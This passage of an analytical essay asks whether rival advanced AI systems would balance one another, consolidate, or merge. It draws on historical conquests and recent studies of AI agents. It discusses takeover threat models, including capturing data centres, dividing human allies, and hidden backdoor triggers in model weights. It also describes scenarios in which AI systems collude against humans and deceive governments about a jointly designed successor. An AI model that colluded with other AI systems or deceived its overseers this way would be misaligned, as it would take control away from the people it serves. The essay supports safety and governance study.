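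Leads that rest on algorithms are probably less secure than leads that rest on chips, because an employee can take an idea to a new company but can't take a data centre. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that groups with modest hardware could soon come close to the best models. Another user replied that Anthropic had said "most" of its models, so the largest could still have needed more hardware. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to discover better algorithms.

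### Is progress speeding up?

If AI progress is accelerating, a lead of the same number of months means a larger lead in capability. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether progress had sped up further inside one company. The METR team spent 11 weeks on internal records and interviews and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

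Halving a doubling time of 5.5 months would raise the value of a three-month lead from 1.5 to 2.1. The finding is also some evidence for a φ above 1, since the company's progress sped up as its systems became more capable, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop this over the next year. The evidence is not conclusive, because the speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the tests also have clear right answers, unlike much of the work of gaining and holding power. If rival companies get the same help from their own systems, they will speed up too, and a φ above 1 would then widen any existing gap between them.

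### Models that outsiders cannot see

All of these comparisons depend on when companies choose to release their models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates, who said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Kaplan's charts include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released.

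Holding models back can even reverse the apparent order. Suppose company A's public model is two months ahead of company B's. If A's best internal model is one month ahead of its public one, and B's is four months ahead of its own, B leads by a month. When an open-weight developer publishes its models as soon as they are ready, its true lag is the public lag plus however long the leader has been holding back. Raschka's 93 days therefore probably underestimate how far Kimi was behind the best model in existence.

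Privileged access solves only part of the problem. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The tests are also becoming less useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures, checked by outside evaluators, on how much AI research AI systems do and how companies divide their computing power.

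Rival developers and governments work from much the same incomplete evidence, plus whatever their spies can find. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two sides can reach different conclusions about which of them is stronger. A coalition might form against a company that is not ahead, or fail to form against one that is ahead but has not released its best model.

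## Which of these conditions would hold among AI systems?

A state well ahead of its rivals could still fail to dominate them, because distance weakened its armies and the generals it sent to govern new provinces might rebel. An AI system with a similar lead would face only some of these obstacles. Unlike ancient conquerors, it would also face governments that can, for now, switch it off.

### Could copies run a larger organisation?

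Weak administration did much to stop Europe's would-be conquerors, while Qin's conquest of its rivals owed much to strong administration. Large organisations are hard to run partly because their members want different things. Officials pocket taxes, for example, and managers hide bad news from their superiors. The number of working relationships also grows faster than the number of people, since ten people can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950.

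Many industries favour large firms, because a larger firm spreads its fixed costs over more sales, but firms stop growing when the cost of coordinating their employees cancels this advantage. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that AI could remove much of this limit. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) If all the workers were copies of one AI system that did what the chief executive wanted, the company would have much less need to monitor them or design bonuses to keep them honest. The copies would not need identical goals, as long as they all served the same person. *AGIs as collectives* predicts that developers would have other strong incentives to copy one system many times and let the copies share what they learn.

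A made-up example shows how much could change. Suppose that each worker produces 1 unit, but spends 0.001 units on coordination for every worker in the organisation. An organisation with *n* workers then has a net output of

*n − 0.001n²*

The total peaks at 500 workers. If shared goals removed 90% of the coordination cost, it would peak at 5,000.

Empires may have had a similar limit. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* (2020) estimated that premodern empires seldom grew much beyond 60 million people by conquest. The Mongol empire reached about 110 million and split in a war of succession within a generation. The estimate is rough, and China's Qing dynasty later ruled about 300 million people. But AI copies with shared goals might avoid wars of succession.

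Dai thought some countries might put their whole economy under one AI system and outcompete those that did not. If the others quickly did the same, there would be fewer firms but as many poles as before. On this argument, a single winner would emerge only if one side had much better AI or reorganised much sooner. A country might well be slow to reorganise, because it would have to take companies away from their owners.

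It is also uncertain whether copies would share goals. Copies with identical code would still be rivals if each sought influence for itself, whereas copies that all worked for the success of one company would have no reason to fight over its direction.

### What goes wrong in teams of AI agents

Copies with the same goal may still work together badly. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of AI agents, which are models that can take a series of actions on a computer, on 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same software and could send messages to its partner. Agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. They sent vague or late messages, broke promises and misjudged what their partners were doing.

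Conflicting aims did not cause these failures. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) found that two Claude agents' accuracy fell from 58% to 25% as their instructions lost detail, while a single agent's fell from 89% to 56%. The difficulty of making compatible decisions while working separately accounted for 16 percentage points of the gap between pairs and single agents, and unequal information accounted for another 11. Restoring the full instructions was enough to recover the single agent's 89%. Dai's argument is about the costs that arise when workers want different things, so it covers neither problem.

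*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can coordinate without a prior agreement. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees the pair a total of 5. She can also signal with a light without giving up points, but the players have never agreed what the light means. Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog.

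Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made coordination worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. It played as if its copy would understand a convention that it did not follow itself. Coordination improved when all the agents received the same written principles for it.

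*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with copies. The researchers told 13 models that the other players were running the same model, then had them play single-round games without communicating. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna came close to the best joint result in several kinds of two-player game. Several small open-weight models did badly when the copies had to choose different roles, because identical reasoning tended to lead them to the same choice. The small models did worse in groups of four to six. The researchers didn't test the two commercial models in groups because of the cost.

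The way a team is organised also matters. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared 260 set-ups with equal computing budgets. Teams did up to 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which they could divide up, but up to 70% worse at planning a sequence of steps. Errors multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked independently, but only about 4-fold when a central coordinator checked their work, so AI systems too may need something like a bureaucracy.

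*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested teams of up to 32 agents on software projects. Teams of about eight used the least computing per agent, and larger teams used more. This is only a rough guide to the best team size, because it doesn't measure how much each agent achieves.

These are all failures of skill, whereas empires broke up mostly through failures of loyalty. Rome's rebellious generals coordinated their armies well and used them against one another. Skill is easier to improve than loyalty. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were more than a year old by late 2026, and the newer models that Sinishaw and colleagues tested did well in pairs. But Hayler and colleagues found that more capable models did not reliably do better, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. Copies may eventually make very large organisations possible,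 but the experiments so far do not show that they do.

### Captured chips and captured land

Conquered land rarely made a state stronger immediately, because the victor had to garrison it, replace or win over its officials, and wait for taxes. Qin and Rome made use of conquered land unusually quickly.

A captured data centre could be useful much sooner, because its chips will run whatever software their new controller loads. An AI system that doubled its supply of chips by capture could soon run twice as many copies of itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect power to depend on how capable a country's AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. If they are right, cumulativity would be higher than in almost any historical conquest, which would give strong AI systems more reason to attack.

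But the attacker has to capture the chips intact. Whoever controls the building can cut the power or wreck the machines first, whereas a retreating army could burn crops but not destroy the land. Chips also become obsolete within a few years, so a conqueror without chip factories would have to keep capturing more. Stealing a model makes the thief stronger without making the victim weaker, because the victim keeps its own copy, so this kind of theft helps laggards more than leaders.

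Local resistance would matter less to an AI system that took over a rival's chips than it did to Napoleon in Spain, because chips can't resist a new owner. The engineers who maintain the chips might still refuse to cooperate, and the AI system would depend on these engineers until machines could do their work.

### Does distance still protect the weak?

Boulding's gradient protected weak states because armies lost strength as they travelled, but software loses almost none. A copy of an AI system on another continent is as capable as the original, and an attack over a network can arrive in less than a second. In a contest between AI systems over the internet, a small advantage might therefore be enough to defeat a rival anywhere. The rival could partly protect its most important machines by disconnecting them, but this would make them less useful.

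AI systems run on machines that have physical locations. A few companies make the most advanced chips, with much of the production in Taiwan, and the largest data centres are visible from space. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. An AI system would be much weaker wherever it needed power stations, factories or soldiers that it did not control. Distance therefore still helps states resist an AI system, but it does little to protect AI systems from one another.

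This would change if AI systems spread into space. An attacker would need years to reach a rival around another star, and the rival could use that time to prepare.

### Copying the leader

After its defeat in 1806, Prussia took about six years to rebuild its army partly along French lines. An AI developer can copy a rival faster by reading published research, hiring the rival's staff, or training its own model on the outputs of the rival's model, a method called distillation. A spy who steals a finished model gets all its abilities at once. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single unknown flaw in a phone or a workplace chat program would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

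The short lag between closed and open-weight models suggests that copying already works well, which helps keep several developers near the frontier. Secrecy could slow copying, because outsiders cannot distil a model that its developer uses only internally. A rival that steals the model still needs chips to run it.

Copying may also produce rivals that are independent in name only. Ancient states that copied one another's military and tax systems remained enemies, but AI systems that learn from one another's outputs might acquire similar goals as well as similar skills. If they could also coordinate, they would function as a single pole in the balance of power.

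### Where new rivals could come from

As Dehio argued, Europe's balance was preserved partly by powers that arrived from outside the system. AI has had many newcomers too, including xAI, but in a worldwide system they have to emerge from within. A newcomer must obtain chips, electricity and staff where established powers can see it and may be able to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced chips and keep them away from terrorists and small hostile states. The same controls could also keep out a legitimate competitor.

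A new power could also emerge inside a leading developer. Each new model may be more capable than the one that helped build it, and may not share its goals. A dominant AI system that kept building better successors would risk being replaced by one of them, but if it stopped, rivals would have time to catch up. Dominant states in the ancient Near East also usually lost their lead through internal trouble.

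### Three small armies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) offered three conquests as evidence that an AI system might take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. This would mean that a world of many AI systems is not necessarily safe from any one of them, even if the others could combine against it.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he captured the capital of the Aztec empire, an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized its emperor at a meeting and later ruled through puppets. The Spanish needed another 40 years to complete their control. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about 1,000 European soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did, but by 1513 he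 had taken a string of important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

Kokotajlo credits these men with somewhat better technology and more skill and experience in this kind of expedition. They did not have to defeat everyone at once, because each success brought allies for the next fight. An AI system might take over in the same way, without a great technological leap. Its opponents might have to fight other humans who were taking its advice.

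The first historical objection concerns disease. According to EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans*, smallpox contributed to the collapse of Aztec resistance, and an epidemic had also struck the Incas before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had fled their capital in 1520, and that it also killed his allies. Disease also did not help Afonso. The reply is convincing about Afonso but less so about the Americas, where epidemics may have done most of their damage by killing leaders and causing disorder.

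Local allies are a bigger problem for the comparison, because they made the final siege in 1521 closer to an uprising against a regional hegemon than to a victory of 500 men over millions. Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, while the Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. The archaeologist David Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without native allies, above all the people of Tlaxcala. Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for decades and supplied warriors, food and a place to retreat to.

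The political scientist J. C. Sharman doubts that Europeans had much military advantage. In *Myths of military revolution*, he attributes their expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local support and, even more, to deference towards strong non-Western states. According to Hoopla's summary, his book *Empires of the Weak* adds that Europeans won control of the seas by default, because the region's land powers were largely indifferent to it. If he is right, Afonso's ports are poor evidence that a small force can defeat large ones that are determined to stop it.

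Kokotajlo also said that the conquistadors had few failures. A review of *Empires of the Weak* in the Asian Review of Books mentions some that he left out. Portugal and the Habsburgs spent huge amounts of money and many soldiers in North Africa but gained little, and Oman captured the Portuguese fortress at Mombasa in 1698.

These objections weaken the claim that a tiny force can win with a modest advantage. They do not show that being numerous keeps groups safe, because the Aztecs' enemies were numerous and still ended up under Spanish rule. By helping the Spanish fight the Aztecs, the Tlaxcaltecs strengthened a power that proved to be a greater threat to them, as the Greek states had done when they called in Rome.

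Carballo explains that the mistake was easy to make because Aztec rulers took tribute but mostly left local governments alone, and Tlaxcala expected similar treatment from Spain. AI systems might be harder to fool, since they would know a good deal about one another and could read about Cortés. Humans who had to choose between rival AI systems would be more like Tlaxcala, because they would be dealing with a new kind of power whose intentions they could not easily judge.

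### Attack, defence and sabotage

Weak states are more likely to survive when defence is easier than attack. It is unclear whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues see a strong advantage for attackers in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. But defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software, and they have better access to that software than attackers do.

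It also matters whether an AI system can seize its rivals' computers or only destroy them. Seizing them makes the attacker stronger each time, while destroying them only makes it safer, and even a weak rival may be able to do unacceptable damage in return, as small nuclear powers can. Plurality is most fragile when a surprise attack could remove a rival's ability to strike back, because everyone then has a reason to attack first. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* (2025) lists preemptive attack among the dangers of a race for sole control, since states with nuclear weapons might attack if they merely believed that one project was about to take over.

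Hendrycks and colleagues think the same fear could preserve a balance among states. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. States would not try to build an AI system capable of dominating the world, because they would expect a rival to sabotage the project. The rival could begin by spying and then secretly interfere with the model's training. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks or even strike the data centre.

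Buck-passing would weaken a threat of sabotage less than it weakens an alliance, because a single state could sabotage an AI project without matching its owner's strength. The owner would therefore have to satisfy every rival capable of sabotage, while a conqueror only has to defeat the coalition that actually forms.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the stalemate to maintain itself. They want rivals to build data centres away from cities and to state in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project. Inspections would help states tell such projects from ordinary commercial services. They also suggest an understanding not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

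Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already reached a less hopeful conclusion from similar premises. If a state believed that a rival's AI would permanently defeat its nuclear deterrent, it might risk a limited attack, hoping the war would stay limited. Because of the commitment problem, a state that expects to become much weaker soon may also prefer to fight now. Katzke and Futerman see preventive attacks as a likely cause of war between great powers. They propose an agreement not to build superintelligence, with checks on compliance, because each state would prefer joint restraint to a race if it could trust the others.

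Deterrence also requires states to recognise a dangerous project in time. A nuclear test is hard to miss, but AI models improve in steps, and companies may keep the best ones to themselves. As Katzke and Futerman note, rivals can probably keep up without sabotage if progress is gradual. If it is sudden, they may not notice until it is too late. Past experience with sabotage is not very reassuring either. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian uranium enrichment equipment without ending the programme.

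Even successful deterrence would preserve a balance among states, not among AI systems. Attacking one data centre would not stop a system that had already spread to computers in many countries. Sabotage also would not stop governments from gradually coming to rely on AI for their own decisions.

### An authority above the rivals

Unlike states under anarchy, AI systems have an authority above them, because governments can seize their hardware or order their owners to shut them down. While that remains true, rivalry among AI systems will resemble competition among firms more than war among states, and governments can use competition law to keep several developers in business. A government can also reduce the number of developers by nationalising its leading ones and combining them, as Dai thought some governments might.

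An authority of this kind tends to lose control over subordinates who depend on it less, as the conquistadors show. The Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force about twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, and Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. Afonso, who relied more on reinforcements and support from home, lost his post after rivals at the Portuguese court worked against him. AI systems currently depend on humans for electricity, chips and repairs, so their position is closer to Afonso's, but this dependence will shrink as robots take over physical work. A government that runs its police and army with AI will also depend on the systems it is supposed to control.

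In the table, a condition is "reversed" if it pushes AI systems in the opposite direction from how it usually pushed states.

| Condition | Compared with historical states | Likely effect among AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulativity | Carries over, probably stronger | Toward one power if attackers can capture chips in working order |
| Speed of emulation | Carries over, usually faster | Toward several powers, unless secrecy or a shortage of chips stops imitators |
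| Ease of dividing opponents | Carries over | Toward one power, especially if humans misjudge which AI system to support |
| Arrival of new powers | Carries over in part | Toward several powers while newcomers can get chips, though none can come from outside |
| Loss-of-strength gradient | Reversed over networks; carries over for hardware | Toward one power in contests over networks; toward several where control of territory matters |
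| Local identity and norms | Reversed for captured chips; carries over for the people who run them | Toward one power as AI systems come to need fewer human workers |
| Outside enforcer | Reversed: states had none, but AI systems have one for now | Toward several powers while governments can and do enforce competition law |
| Administrative capacity | Unknown | Toward one power if one side's copies share goals and learn to coordinate before its rivals' do |
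| Offence and defence | Unknown | Toward one power if attackers can seize computers or prevent retaliation; otherwise toward several |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Unknown | Toward several states if rivals detect dangerous projects in time, but with a risk of war |

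## Would AI systems merge or make a binding deal instead of balancing?

Rivals that fear one another can fight, stay on guard, or put themselves under a common authority, either by merging or by signing an enforceable treaty. Balance-of-power theory mostly leaves out this kind of consolidation because it deals with what states do when one of them threatens to dominate the rest. States have seldom consolidated this way, but some writers expect advanced AI systems to find it much easier.

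### States that united by choice

In 1787 the American states drafted a constitution that created a federal government above them. In his 1995 article *The Philadelphian system*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney places the union of 1787 to 1861 between anarchy and hierarchy, and calls this form "negarchy". The union addressed the danger of war between the states, and also the danger that a government strong enough to prevent war would become a despotism. Deudney argues that the union was not a real state, because it had no monopoly of legitimate violence, but that its members had too little autonomy to form a system of states.

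Joining the Union was fairly safe because the states gave up little. The National Interest's *In Our Own Image* describes a federal government with few powers, mostly over war and foreign affairs, and a very small standing army. Most military strength lay in the states' own militias, so a state could resist if the others broke the bargain. The militias also made it possible to leave, and eleven states did in 1860 and 1861. The rest fought a four-year war to bring them back.

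Deudney and Ikenberry, in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, describe a looser arrangement called *co-binding*, in which states restrain one another by tying themselves into shared institutions. When West Germany rebuilt its army in the 1950s, for example, it put its forces under NATO command, which reassured its neighbours. Deudney and Ikenberry argue that theories of balance and hegemony cannot explain why relations between the United States and its European and Asian partners stayed so stable.

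Such unions are rare among great powers. None of the eight older systems that Kaufman and colleagues studied was unified by agreement among its great powers. Some modern unions have been brief, such as the one between Egypt and Syria, which lasted from 1958 to 1961. William Riker argued in *Federalism* (1964) that federations usually form in response to a military threat or opportunity outside their borders, and the American states bordered British and Spanish territory. A union of all the leading AI systems would have no outside rival to hold it together, except perhaps the humans who might shut the systems down. The American union also eventually added another great power to the existing great-power system rather than ending that system.

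Marquis and Coyne, in *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*, reject the idea that the American arrangement could work between nations. A Carnegie Council review of Deudney's later book *Bounding Power* distinguishes restraints on violence that come from material conditions, such as a mountain range or a lack of advanced weapons, from restraints that people build. AI systems on a shared network would face a further difficulty because they would have few natural barriers between them and would have to build nearly all of their restraints.

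### Why a deal beats a war

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers how a singleton could form even after several superintelligent systems have emerged. Another technological leap might give one of them a decisive advantage, or they might unite by treaty. A treaty would let them avoid wars and arms races and settle space together.

The reasoning starts from the waste of war. Suppose that systems A and B are competing for resources worth 100. A would win a war 60% of the time and B 40%, and fighting would cost each side 10. A can expect 50 from a war (60% of 100, minus 10), and B can expect 30. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70. In general, A's share has to lie between

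*A's chance of winning × total − A's cost of war*

and

*A's chance of winning × total + B's cost of war*

The range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting. If each side would lose only 1 by fighting, A's share would have to fall between 59 and 61. An AI system that could capture a rival's chips undamaged would lose little by fighting, which would leave little room for a deal.

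The two sides can disagree somewhat about their strength and still find a split they both accept. If A puts its chance of winning at 60% and B puts its own at 55%, A will accept no less than 50 and B no less than 45, which leaves 5 to spare. In this example, a deal exists as long as the two estimates add up to no more than 120%.

A and B still have to choose a point within the range. A rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 would divide the savings from avoiding war equally, which gives A 60 and B 40. The rule gives a side more when it would lose less from fighting, so A would get 65 if it stood to lose only 5 and B stood to lose 15.

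*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shows how lopsided a deal could be. Two AI systems with aims hostile to humanity, Agent-4 and Deep-2, face Elara-3, an American system that serves human interests. The hostile pair estimate their chance of taking over at 10%, but the deal gives them three-quarters of outer space. Elara-3 accepts because a war would kill many people and because it prefers a smaller but certain share to a gamble. It also keeps Earth, in which the others have little interest.

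Some prizes cannot be divided, such as the right to decide what happens to one particular planet. If A would win a war for the planet 60% of the time, A and B could instead hold a lottery with the same odds and avoid the damage of fighting. But if A lost the lottery, it could go to war anyway and still win 60% of the time. B would then lose the planet 84% of the time overall, so it would refuse a lottery that nobody could enforce.

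States fail to make binding deals because they hide information and cannot commit themselves, as Fearon and Powell explained. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that AI could enforce such deals, since an AI system in control of weapons might give strong guarantees that it would follow fixed rules indefinitely. The essay predicts that either one actor will outgrow the rest or the rivals will use AI to negotiate a settlement, and that both outcomes end in a singleton. It makes an exception for systems that value each other's losses for their own sake, since war would partly benefit them.

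Better enforcement does not guarantee better bargaining, because a system that can bind itself to a treaty can also bind itself to a threat. If A commits to accepting no less than 65 percent of what they are dividing and B commits to accepting no less than 40 percent, they will fight, even though both would prefer a 60–40 split to fighting.

### Reading code and building a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the stronger claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that sufficiently intelligent AI systems could probably act as a single agent, because they could reason about one another's code. If so, humans could not stay safe by setting such systems against each other.

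The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how readable code can make a promise credible. Two players each submit a program to play one round of a game in which both gain by cooperating but each gains more by cheating. The programs can read each other before they move. One possible program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and cheats otherwise. When both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can do better by switching programs. The method works only if each player knows that the program it reads is the one that will run.

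Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, proposed a way around that problem. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which means bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which means managing people with interests of their own. Two AI systems could merge without that difficulty by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then transferring everything they owned to it. Each would only have to check the new system during construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI was running. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton.

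A successor that maximizes a weighted average of A's and B's goals won't necessarily divide resources in proportion to the weights. Suppose it has 100 units of resources and gives A's goal a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4. If every unit adds the same benefit to either goal, the successor would spend all 100 on A's goal, because each unit adds more to the weighted average there. If returns diminish so that each doubling of resources adds the same benefit, it would spend 60 on A's goal and 40 on B's. B should therefore insist on guaranteed resources unless it knows how the returns to both goals change as spending increases.

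Differences of belief complicate the contract further. In 2017 Andrew Critch showed that two parties with different expectations will both prefer a successor that gives increasing weight to the goals of whichever party predicts events better. Each agrees because it expects to be the better predictor.

### The deal in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, describes how such a merger might happen. In one of its two endings, the leading American system, Agent-5, and its Chinese rival have different goals that their makers did not intend. They agree to support each other against humans. In 2028 each persuades its own side's military to build new weapons. In 2029 they propose peace, and each country replaces its AI with Consensus-1, a successor that the two systems design together. The governments believe it will serve both nations, but it serves a compromise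 between the two AIs' goals.

In *AI 2027*, the countries replace their systems in stages, under inspection. Neither would want to cheat partway through, because a side that broke the agreement when 30% of its machines were running the new system would have to fight that 30% as well as everything the other side had.

This protection is weaker early on, especially against a stronger party. If A has 60 units of computing power and B has 40, and A breaks the deal after replacing 10% of its machines, A has 54 units against 46. The sides are even once A has replaced one-sixth of its machines, and A is weaker after that. B could protect itself by insisting that A replace one-sixth of its machines before B replaces any. A would then depend on B to carry out its side of the deal, but if B refused, any of its machines that had already switched would fight alongside A's.

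In the 2026 scenario, two systems merge in a different way. A Chinese system called Deep-1 obtains a copy of Agent-4, and the two mix hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout the same company's operations. Each then depends on the other, so they don't need a new system with combined goals.

### Could a rival check the successor?

Dai wrote in 2008, when many people pictured an advanced AI as a program with an explicit goal. Developers now train neural networks, whose goals they cannot simply read from the learned weights. *Freeing Thucydides* concedes that inspecting weights does not by itself show how a system will behave. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed that someone training some kinds of model can plant a hidden trigger. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical test will find the trigger, even with full access to the weights.

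Training a successor together removes some of this danger, because both sides can watch the data and the machines. One side might still slip in examples that give the successor a secret loyalty. Any tool for detecting this would itself need checking.

*Freeing Thucydides* replies that the parties need only enough verification to make the deal better than its alternative. The earlier example gives a rough idea of how much, if we assume a 60–40 split and that a side gets nothing when the other has secretly corrupted the successor.

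| Cost of war to each side | Shares for A that both prefer to war | Confidence A needs that the successor is honest | Confidence B needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58 to 62 | 97% | 95% |
| 10 | 50 to 70 | 83% | 75% |
| 25 | 35 to 85 | 58% | 38% |

Imperfect inspection is enough to support a deal when war would be ruinous, but it is almost useless when war would do little damage. The stronger side also needs more confidence before it agrees, because it gives up a better chance of winning. Superhuman systems might reach these levels of confidence by methods that human inspectors lack, but nobody has yet demonstrated a way for one advanced neural network to determine another's goals with known reliability.

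### Goals, owners and governments

An AI system would also have to know what it wanted before it could write its goals into a successor. *AI 2027* describes one system's goals as a messy collection of drives towards research, knowledge and power. Even a system that understood its own drives would have to train them into the successor, which is the alignment problem its makers failed to solve. *AI 2027* assumes superintelligent systems will solve it, and argues that anyone who can make an AI follow a written specification can make it follow a treaty. The AIs in the 2026 scenario think they have probably built their bargain into the enforcer, but they cannot rule out a mistake.

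A treaty that divides resources is less demanding than a merger. Each party keeps its own goals, so the enforcer has to understand only who may use what. In the 2026 scenario, this kind of treaty gives half of space to Deep-2 and a quarter each to Agent-4 and Elara-3. The parties still have to trust the enforcer to follow the rules, but they do not have to agree on how to describe one another's values.

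Human control is a separate obstacle. A system cannot guarantee that it will keep a deal if its owners can retrain it to want something else or shut it down. Governments could make agreements on their systems' behalf, but they may not want to. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese diplomats consider several joint arrangements in December 2027 and choose none. Neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither believes that the available technology can guarantee the other's honesty. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that this reluctance will fade as leaders come to rely on AI for their armies and economies, because they would already trust the systems recommending a deal. That may be true, but leaders who depend so heavily on an AI system may no longer be able to judge its advice.

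### When strength changes before the deal is done

Building an enforcer takes time, and until it is ready the parties face the usual commitment problem if their relative strength is changing. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 60% to 85% during construction. A will then leave B no more than 25. B can expect 30 by fighting now, so it will attack unless A can compensate it immediately.

If A's chance rose only to 75%, B could in principle still receive as much as 35. But if they divided the savings from peace equally at that point, B would receive 25 and would again prefer to fight now. With an equal split, a shift of more than 10 percentage points would ruin the deal.

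The parties could avoid this by first freezing their strengths, which requires simpler checks than a merger. In the 2026 scenario, countries shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between many of the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a better system. Inspectors can confirm this by visiting the buildings. The restrictions cause severe economic damage. Factories need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only the enforcer, and intelligence agencies have to keep hidden computing power below 5% of the total. The agreement could collapse at any time during that year.

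*Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that faster change makes promises harder to keep, but argues that it also raises the stakes, which adds to the pressure to negotiate. One reader objected that higher stakes might instead make the uncertainty intolerable and lead to war. The example supports the reader's view when power shifts quickly and war would do little damage, and the essay's view when war would do great damage. Small agreements, such as a limit on training, could slow the shift in power enough for larger ones to follow.

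The period before a deal becomes binding is therefore a greater obstacle than the difference in goals. Two systems with incompatible aims can still divide resources, but even two with similar aims may fight if one expects to be much weaker before anything can bind the other. Systems far more capable than today's might shorten this period. The case for expecting them to merge is strongest if they reach that level while they are still closely matched and war would greatly damage both.

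### How many powers does a merger leave?

Writers label the result of a merger or binding deal differently. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives a 25% probability to a multipolar outcome, 17% to a unipolar one and 58% to existential catastrophe. The essay counts both a joint superintelligence project and a treaty that AI systems enforce as multipolar, the former because no single nation gains a decisive advantage. Either could be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, so worlds with a single power at the top account for much of the essay's 25%.

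Bostrom's usage fits the idea of a pole better. If the enforcer controls the weapons and no member can leave against its will, the world has one pole, even if the treaty is fair to them all. If the members keep enough strength to defend themselves and the treaty depends on them to punish violations, several poles remain. The American union before 1861 was somewhere between the two, and its status became clear only when some states tried to leave.

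A merger can also preserve a balance. If the strongest system has 40 units of strength and three others have 20 each, any two of the three could match it by merging, without the buck-passing that weakens an ordinary alliance. If only two blocs remained, they might find a final merger harder than the earlier ones. Dai raised this possibility for minds that cannot merge outright and instead rewrite themselves to share a goal. They might need a trusted third party to check the change, and the last two blocs would not have one.

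## What follows for scenarios of gradual loss of control?

Whether AI systems fight, balance or merge determines how many powers remain among them, but not when humans lose control, which could happen well before that contest is over. Writers on AI have described four main paths to that loss of control.

| Path | How humans lose control | Powers left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting plurality | Gradually, to many systems | Several |
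| Later consolidation | Gradually, to many systems | One |
| Early takeover | Quickly, to one system and its copies | One |
| Merger | Gradually or quickly, depending on when the systems unite | One bloc |

A world of rival AI systems that stays plural and one that later consolidates start the same way, so people who were losing control could not tell which one they were in.

### Many systems and no winner

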